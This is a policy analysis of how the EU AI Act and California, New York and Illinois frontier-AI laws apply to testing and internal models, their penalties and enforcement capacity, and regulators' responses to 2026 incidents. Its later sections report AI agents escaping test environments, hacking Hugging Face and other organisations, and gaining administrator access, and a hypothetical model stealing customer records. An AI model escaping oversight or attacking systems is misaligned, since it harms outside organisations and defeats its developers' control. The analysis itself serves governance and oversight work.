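The European Commission holds that some duties already apply while a company is testing a model it means to sell in Europe, though it accepts Article 2(8) "as a general matter". A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that training will cross the compute threshold, document how it trained and tested the model, and assess systemic risks, which under Article 55 include those that "may stem from the development" of the model. The AI Office expects to start talking to developers early in the development phase.

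The Commission's guidelines support this view by treating development and sale as parts of one lifecycle. The lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and includes everything the same developer later does to the model. So a developer can't argue that its test version was a different model that it never marketed. Freshfields explains that, under the Act's recitals, developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and protect the model from intruders throughout the lifecycle. Pistillo also reads Article 55 and the Code as requiring work before launch.

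Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued the opposite in the Euronews article *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. The word "any" in Article 2(8) supports this view well, as does the European Commission's general FAQ, which describes research, development and prototyping before release as "not subject to this regulation" and does not mention any duties that start earlier.

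The Commission has the better argument about models that a company goes on to sell. If Article 2(8) postponed every duty until launch, the two-week notice would make little sense, since it can fall due before training has finished. The reference to development in Article 55 would also serve little purpose. But Article 55 can be read more narrowly. A developer might have to show, once it sells a model, that it had properly assessed the risks of developing it, while a careless test would break no rule when it happened. The Commission could then penalise the company for its conduct during development, but only after the launch.

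An unnamed Commission official, by contrast, told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That position is harder to find in the text, because placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company whose agent escapes hasn't supplied the model to anyone. An escape is better evidence that the company assessed its risks badly. The Commission may make that argument about the break-ins of summer 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It would still need to show that the duty to assess risk applied to the models involved.

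Whether the EU's early duties apply to a model that never goes on sale may depend on what the company intended. The Commission's questions and answers describe these duties as applying to models "intended for" the market. A company that cancels a launch after a bad test may have owed them until it changed its mind, while one that always planned to keep the model for itself may never have owed them. The AI Office would need internal documents to tell the two cases apart.

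### Models that never go on sale

Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's report on its July 2026 incident, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The lifecycle argument provides little basis for applying the Act to such a model unless the model is an early version of a product. Andrš still warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

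Pistillo offers a way to bring these models in without a sale.

1. To get much use out of a model, a company has to connect it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the company makes that system available for its own use in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as being on the market.

Under the Commission's reading of recital 97, the company also could not rely on the exception for internal processes if the model has systemic risk.

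This argument's weakness is that it relies on a recital. Article 2 mentions putting *systems* into service but, for general-purpose models, mentions only placing them on the market. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pistillo rejects a reading of another recital because it would contradict an article, and a company's lawyers could make the same objection here. Pistillo answers that recital 97 helps interpret the Act's articles without contradicting them. Excluding these models would also be odd, because the Act might then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. The Commission's guidelines lend some support to Pistillo's reading by listing a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market.

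Even if Pistillo is right about the recital, the EU rules would apply only if the company uses the system in the EU. Use by engineers in a Dublin office would probably be enough, but use only by engineers in San Francisco would not.

Pistillo suggests that the Act might also apply if the San Francisco engineers sent the system's research results to colleagues in Europe, because Article 2 covers foreign companies when people in the EU use an AI system's output. But that part of Article 2 mentions only systems, so it's doubtful that it would trigger the duties for general-purpose models. A company that kept both the model and its output away from its European staff would have a strong case that the Act doesn't apply. Pistillo calls the whole question open.

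### Internal use under state law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. The developer must also send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Both duties apply whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. According to METR, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule with the Office. Failing to send a required summary can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

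California may not learn much from the summaries. The developer chooses how to assess the risk and sends the state a summary rather than the test results. By the time it arrives, staff may have been using the model for three months. The threshold for catastrophic risk is high, so an internal model that might cause $100 million in damage wouldn't qualify. The duty also doesn't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, though Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest that such a model can be among the most capable in the world.

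METR lists internal-use reporting among the duties that New York and Illinois share with California, so large developers should expect to report in those states too from January 2027. The RAISE Act's territorial limit matters more for internal models than for publicly sold ones, because a company could more easily avoid the law by ensuring that nobody in New York builds or uses the model. Until Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, a developer's summaries for that state will probably rely on assessments under its California framework.

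### Three cases

Heron's developer, the San Francisco company that has signed the Code, plans to start selling the model in Europe on 1 July 2027. Suppose that the company also launches Heron in California that day, that Heron's training passes 10^26 operations in March, and that the company earns more than $500 million a year. From 1 April, its engineers use a test version of Heron to write software. The company also has a larger model, Osprey, which it will use only for its own AI research.

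| Model | What the EU's AI Office receives | What California receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron, on sale from 1 July | Notice by 15 February; safety framework by 22 March; model report by 1 July, or by 22 July with an interim report at launch; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Public transparency report by 1 July; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
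| Heron's test version, April to June | The same notice and framework, but no separate report on the test version; lawyers dispute whether incident reports are due | Summary of risks from internal use every three months; critical safety incidents on the same deadlines |
| Osprey, never on sale | Probably nothing if the company keeps it out of the EU; possibly the full set of duties if European staff use it | Summary of risks from internal use every three months; critical safety incidents on the same deadlines |

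Once Heron is on sale, both systems clearly apply. The AI Office receives more detail, and the public can read California's transparency report.

The rules are harder to apply to the test version. Suppose that on 20 May it breaks out of a simulated network and steals a real retailer's customer records, and the company finds out the same day. If the duty to report incidents already applies, the company must tell the AI Office by 25 May. If Scannell is right, it doesn't have to tell the Office. Because nobody was hurt, California probably wouldn't require an incident report either, unless Heron escaped through the kind of deception that SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident. The next quarterly summary might mention the theft, but only if the company considered it when assessing catastrophic risk.

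The AI Office should learn something at launch about the three months the engineers will have spent working with the model. Under the Code, Heron's model report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

Osprey's developer must send California summaries for as long as it uses the model, but it never has to publish a transparency report. In the EU, the company's duties might depend on whether it gives the Dublin office access to Osprey. The AI Office could still learn of Osprey through Heron's report, because the report's six-month development outline must cover any help from other AI models. If Osprey is going to help improve Heron, the outline should include this, but it need not include the results of any safety tests on Osprey.

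## Penalties and the capacity to enforce

The maximum fine the European Commission could impose on Alphabet under the AI Act is thousands of times the maximum California could win for one violation of SB 53. Neither maximum is a good guide to what a company will pay, because an authority first has to discover and prove a breach, and the teams that would do this are small.

### The Commission's powers

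The European Commission can begin by demanding the technical documentation and safety records that a developer must keep, along with anything else it needs to judge compliance, according to *Article 91*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal warning from the scientific panel. Article 92 of the EU AI Act requires the Office to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it starts.

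The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, which lets other software use a model. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are more specific. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and whatever access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which keeps the developer from learning what they are looking for.

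Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a developer, although the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. It can tell a developer to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

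Article 93 doesn't mention the duties in Article 55, which cover systemic risk. If Kestrel's developer never tested the model for biological risk, the Commission apparently couldn't use Article 93 to order the test. It could fine the developer for the missing test without evaluating Kestrel, but it could require safeguards only after an evaluation found a serious concern. Oddly, the text doesn't require such a finding before the Commission orders a model withdrawn, only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to consider milder measures first.

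Some cases may end without an order. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission never formally finds that they broke the law. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments.

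The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power could matter a great deal for new models, because developers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch them. But it may be open to challenge, because the Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to fill in the details of a law, and Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

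### One maximum fine

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the developer breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The European Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

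Article 101 has no lower maximum fine for obstruction, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from Article 99. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that Article 99 applies them to companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify AI systems. A lower maximum would reward concealment. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses to hand over its test results risks as large a fine as one that never ran the tests.

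Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group, so a low-earning laboratory with a rich parent company would face a maximum fine based on the parent's sales. The percentage is still lower than in two other European laws that American technology companies know well, the General Data Protection Regulation (4 percent) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms (6 percent).

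### The developer's defence

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days and 50 pages for a response. The developer can ask for more time. An earlier draft allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission in April that the draft "would benefit from significant improvements".

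The developer can see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence without redactions, but they can't show it to their client. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see internal Commission documents.

A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

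The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If Kestrel's developer broke the Act by releasing an untested model on 1 March 2027, the Commission could have until March 2037 to fine it, or longer if the breach continued after the release.

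### What the states can collect

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who acts | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office levies the daily penalty | Attorney General; the emergency management agency levies the daily penalty |

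The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) list the same grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to have an audit. In each state, the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

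Legislators in two of the states had considered much larger sums. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), which gives the text before it was amended. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce his state's law, said of its maximum penalty at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

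New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but a developer that went a year without a statement would owe only $365,000 in daily penalties, plus any unpaid fees. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires New York's office to hold a hearing before it levies the penalties. The Attorney General might also sue for up to $1 million on the ground that the statement is a document the developer had to send.

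Private individuals can't sue for any of these penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. In California, however, employees can sue if a company retaliates against them, and a court can award attorney's fees to those who win, according to AGORA. The Illinois General Assembly's text also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so someone injured in a model-assisted attack could still try an ordinary negligence claim. In New York, a developer can argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

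The EU gives one group of private parties, companies that build products on someone else's model, a formal role in enforcement. They can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the company that complained comment before it closes them.

### Thousands of violations

Alphabet, one of the richest companies these laws cover, faces a maximum EU fine of 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph calculated to be more than €9 billion. The maximum for a developer just over the states' revenue threshold of $500 million is about €15 million.

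For n violations, California's maximum is n × $1 million. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others:

maximum = $1 million + (n − 1) × $3 million

The table counts a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

| Developer | Largest EU fine | California violations needed to match it | New York or Illinois violations needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
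| Alphabet | More than €9 billion | More than 9,000 | More than 3,000 |
| Developer with revenue just over $500 million | About €15 million | 15 | 6 |

Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than two minutes, while the smaller developer takes about 17 hours. A state penalty of that size would therefore hurt the smaller developer more, though still not much.

A developer could not easily commit thousands of violations. A company that released six new frontier models in a year and ignored all of California's paperwork would have failed to produce one framework, six transparency reports and four quarterly summaries on internal use. If each missing document is one violation, the maximum penalty is $11 million. The same eleven failures would cost up to $31 million in New York.

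SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, however, which could greatly change these figures. If a company left its framework unpublished for a year, the Attorney General might argue that each day was a new violation, which would raise the maximum from $1 million to $365 million. On that count, California's maximum would overtake the EU's after about two weeks for the smaller developer and after almost 25 years for Alphabet.

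The daily count is probably wrong. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, from a neighbouring California law on AI, provides that each day a company is in violation "shall be deemed a discrete violation". That law's penalty is only $5,000. California's legislature therefore knew how to require daily counting but didn't do so in SB 53, where each violation can cost two hundred times as much. Courts would still have to decide how to count violations in other cases. If Kestrel's developer skipped a promised test and then claimed to have done it, the state could plausibly count two violations, the skipped test and the false statement.

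The New York and Illinois statutes also do not explain when a violation counts as "subsequent". Two violations in the same lawsuit could cost a company up to $4 million if the second counts as subsequent, or up to $2 million if the higher maximum for subsequent violations applies only after a court has penalised it once.

Actual fines are likely to be well below all these maximums. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the developer made under the Code. A signatory that reports an incident two days late would probably face a much smaller fine than one that hides a dangerous test result, though the same maximum applies to both. The threat of American retaliation over European digital fines may also make the Commission more cautious.

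State financial penalties can't be much of a deterrent to a company of Alphabet's size. A lawsuit might still deter it, because the state would be publicly accusing the company of breaking its own safety promises. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter to any developer, but only if the developer thinks there is a real chance the Commission will build a case against it.

### The AI Office's staff

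In June 2026 the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

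These figures are compatible if 140 is the whole office and the other two are slightly different counts of the unit that examines advanced models. One count might include temporary staff or people about to leave. Neither report explains the gap, but it makes little difference to the comparison with what the office needs.

The group Pour Demain's target of 160 staff by 2030 is for supervising general-purpose models alone, so it is better compared with the team of 36 or 40 than with the whole office of 140. The team would have to grow about fourfold to meet the target. That may overstate the shortage somewhat, because lawyers elsewhere in the office can also work on cases against model developers.

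The office's workload could grow too. Christoph warned in May 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, then still under negotiation, would make the office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms.

The AI Office can get outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, members must be independent of AI companies and should receive adequate pay for work the office requests.

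It is hard to find enough of these people. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own staff. Developers compete for the same specialists because the Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that tests Heron for its developer in the spring might therefore struggle to get appointed to test it for the Commission in the autumn.

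### The states' resources

The state laws require less technical work from the authorities than the EU rules do. None of them gives officials a power to test models like the one in Article 92, and a case over a broken promise may need little more than the developer's framework and proof of what it did. A lawyer who doesn't know how to run the tests can still establish that a developer skipped four weeks of testing it had promised. It would be much harder to show without experts that a developer misled the public about how dangerous a model is.

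California splits the work of enforcing SB 53 between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and the Attorney General's Department of Justice. Both have many other responsibilities, and the law doesn't charge developers a fee to fund them. The Office has hired Michael Chen, a contributor to Ziosi's Carnegie report, so it has at least some specialist knowledge. But the Carnegie report recommends stronger evaluation, which suggests that the state can't yet check much of what developers tell it.

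New York's structure is more promising. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Department of Financial Services has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" under the amended act. The new office also has dedicated funding, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires developers to pay their share of the costs as a condition of operating in the state. The department has long experience supervising large companies, but banks and insurers are very different from frontier developers.

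However, the Attorney General will bring the main lawsuits, not the new office. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) requires the office to review developers' incident reports and consider passing them to the Attorney General. Because the staff who know most about a developer will work in a different agency from those who can seek $3 million from it, enforcement will depend heavily on how readily the office shares what it learns. From January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

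Illinois sends incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, which avoids that problem. Developers pay a proportional share of the agency's estimated costs, including any shortfall from earlier years. With few companies sharing the costs, the fee could exceed the penalties. If the scheme cost $10 million a year to run and five developers split it equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation.

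From 2028, the annual audits will also move much of the checking to private firms that developers pay directly. Illinois may therefore need fewer specialists than its neighbours to find out whether a company followed its framework. But it will need people who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one, and they will normally see only a redacted report.

### The pace of European enforcement

The Digital Services Act is the best available guide to how quickly the Commission might use its new powers. Its rules for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, then against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. The Commission did not issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025.

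If the AI Office followed the same timetable from August 2026, it would open its first formal case around the end of that year and impose its first fine in late 2028. By then, the model at issue would probably be obsolete. A fine could still deter the developer from cutting corners on later models, but the Commission would have to rely on information requests, binding commitments or interim measures to reduce a danger while people were still using the model.

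Christoph argues that early proceedings under the Digital Services Act changed companies' behaviour even without fines, because platforms that had treated the Act as a formality began to take it more seriously. That is plausible, since an investigation takes up a company's time and exposes its internal documents, but Christoph doesn't identify any specific change a platform made.

The AI Office may act more slowly than the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, which had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. Its investigations may also require experiments on a model, whereas officials can examine a social network's complaints system without them. On the other hand, the AI Office has far fewer companies to watch and doesn't have to coordinate 27 national authorities, a task that slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law. The office prefers to begin with informal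 talks, so a developer that keeps talking may be able to put off a formal case for some time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds it difficult to predict how the office will use its formal powers, but notes that it may turn to them if talks don't resolve its concerns.

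## What regulators did after the 2026 incidents

In the second half of 2026, the European Commission and California's Attorney General responded to AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The Commission relied on the AI Act, but by early December it had only asked questions. California went to court, though its two stated claims are based on laws much older than SB 53.

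### The incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models, according to the filing that began the California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic said its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

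OpenAI and outsiders have since found more cases. The state lists attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In another case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The number doesn't show how many cases were serious.

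Both laws are hard to apply to the incidents. The AI Act's duties had applied for almost a year when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that it shouldn't be fined for conduct that ended before then, so the Commission would have a stronger case over any failure that continued into August. SB 53 was fully in force, but most of its incident categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the reported damage was to computer systems.

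### The August requests

The Commission first used its new powers in August, a few weeks after the attacks, when it asked AI developers to detail their security practices. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the request, and Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed it.

The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). One went to more than 30 AI companies and concerned copyright, including their training summaries. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned security. The Commission asked this smaller group how they:

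- protect their models and the buildings and hardware that house them;
- prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- give outside evaluators access, and act on their recommendations;
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the security questions. She said the Commission had left some developers out because it had already held close talks with them in recent months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received the questions, and none had replied by publication.

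These questions closely follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and the Commission might well have asked them even if no agent had escaped. None of the reported questions is about what happened at Hugging Face. The August requests therefore show that the Commission was willing to use its powers within weeks of getting them, but they are weaker evidence that it was responding to the attacks.

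Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing. OpenAI may have reported the attack only as a precaution, but it would have had little reason to report under the Act if it had been certain the Act didn't apply.

### From warnings to possible proceedings

The Commission sharpened its public statements in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission wouldn't discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU, although the answer could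 determine whether most of the Act's duties apply.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. The AI Office had already reviewed documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin that the Office's requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August requests covered the same subjects, so Virkkunen may have been describing both rounds.

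Euronews reported that the EU "is investigating" the companies, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) used similar language. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information". Officials can send such requests to check whether a company complies, without first accusing it of anything or opening a case against it.

Uuk summarises the Commission spokesperson's account of what it asked the two companies:

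- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

The second and third questions could help the Commission with its legal difficulties. The Commission's view is that an escaped model falls under the Act if it affects the EU market, and an attack on a European organisation would help show such an effect. Answers about how the companies changed their practices would cover the period after 2 August.

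Some campaigners think the Commission already has enough grounds to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain told EU leaders that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want officials to be able to check what developers tell them, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

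On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission was still "assessing the replies" from both companies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by then.

If Bloomberg is right, the AI Office will open its first formal cases four or five months after gaining its powers. That is about as fast as the Commission moved under the Digital Services Act, even though the AI Office has a smaller team and a weaker legal basis for cases about testing. Opening a case would not establish that either company had broken the law.

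### California's investigation

By 6 September 2026, California had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law.

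Bonta already had separate influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he and other officials cleared the company's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from it, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI therefore owes California some safety duties that its competitors don't and that don't depend on SB 53.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI supplied only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders in response. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state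 more broadly accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations by withholding details of incidents the company knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to.

The Commission had much the same complaint about the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. Both authorities relied heavily on the companies' accounts of what had happened and were dissatisfied with what they first received.

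### The lawsuit

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the case, which names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The front page of the complaint cites two legal grounds:

- **Unfair competition**, under section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring.
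- **Public nuisance**, under section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to put an end to something that harms or endangers the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) and NPR name the same two claims. Both also report that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties, which punish a company instead of compensating its victims. The title also lists an injunction and "abatement", an order to end the nuisance.

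SB 53 doesn't appear on the complaint's front page or in its opening allegations, where the state would normally cite it alongside the other two statutes if it were suing for SB 53's own penalties. But SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under that claim. For example, the state could argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully by departing from its SB 53 framework.

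The state's allegations that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading statements about its safeguards would suit such an argument. Either act could also violate SB 53, but an internal policy may not be part of OpenAI's published framework, and a poorly secured test may not create a catastrophic risk.

The older laws also have practical advantages. They have no compute threshold, so the state doesn't have to prove how many operations OpenAI used to train an experimental model. They apply whether or not a framework promised better containment. They let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53 doesn't expressly do. If Bonta mainly wants safer testing rather than a few million dollars, he has good reason to rely on them.

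The California Attorney General's office had prepared for this approach before SB 53 existed. Its January 2025 *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* warned businesses that the Unfair Competition Law covers AI and that they could be liable for harm if they used AI negligently.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and California hasn't announced a similar case against either. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

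But a practice can be dangerous even if the whole industry follows it, and Bonta's case is partly about what OpenAI knew. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the state proves these facts, they would distinguish OpenAI from a company that took precautions that failed.

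The public nuisance claim is probably harder to win. The agents attacked a limited number of organisations, and OpenAI could argue that these were separate events that have ended, not a continuing danger to the community. The state answers that similar attacks followed the one on Hugging Face and that OpenAI is still developing more powerful models. The state's argument will be weaker if OpenAI can show that it has since made its tests secure.

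The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models during testing. The EU's Code encourages this where appropriate, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous request. The two positions are compatible if the state objects only to testing models without safeguards in environments they can escape from. An order banning the practice outright would make it harder for OpenAI to meet its commitments in Europe.

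### The Midas Project's complaint

Two months before the lawsuit, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 itself, alleging at least three violations that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires. The company promises in it to assess each new model for the Code's four compulsory risks, which include loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI is supposed to place the model in one of three tiers, each with different safeguards. But it didn't include tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

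"Once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it," Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune.

OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. The company calls that policy the foundation of its approach and describes the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

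This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI carried out an assessment and published the result under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI might have assigned the missing tiers privately, but it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If such a model's system card has no assessment of loss of control, that would be evidence that OpenAI either skipped the assessment or left out the results.

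California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks. The Midas Project is therefore asking California to enforce a policy that OpenAI wrote partly for Europe. The AI Office may already know from OpenAI's confidential model reports whether the tiers exist.

Attorney General Bonta could prove much of this case by comparing two public documents, but he had not announced such a case by the time he sued in November. He may consider the omission minor, disagree with the Midas Project's interpretation, or still be investigating.

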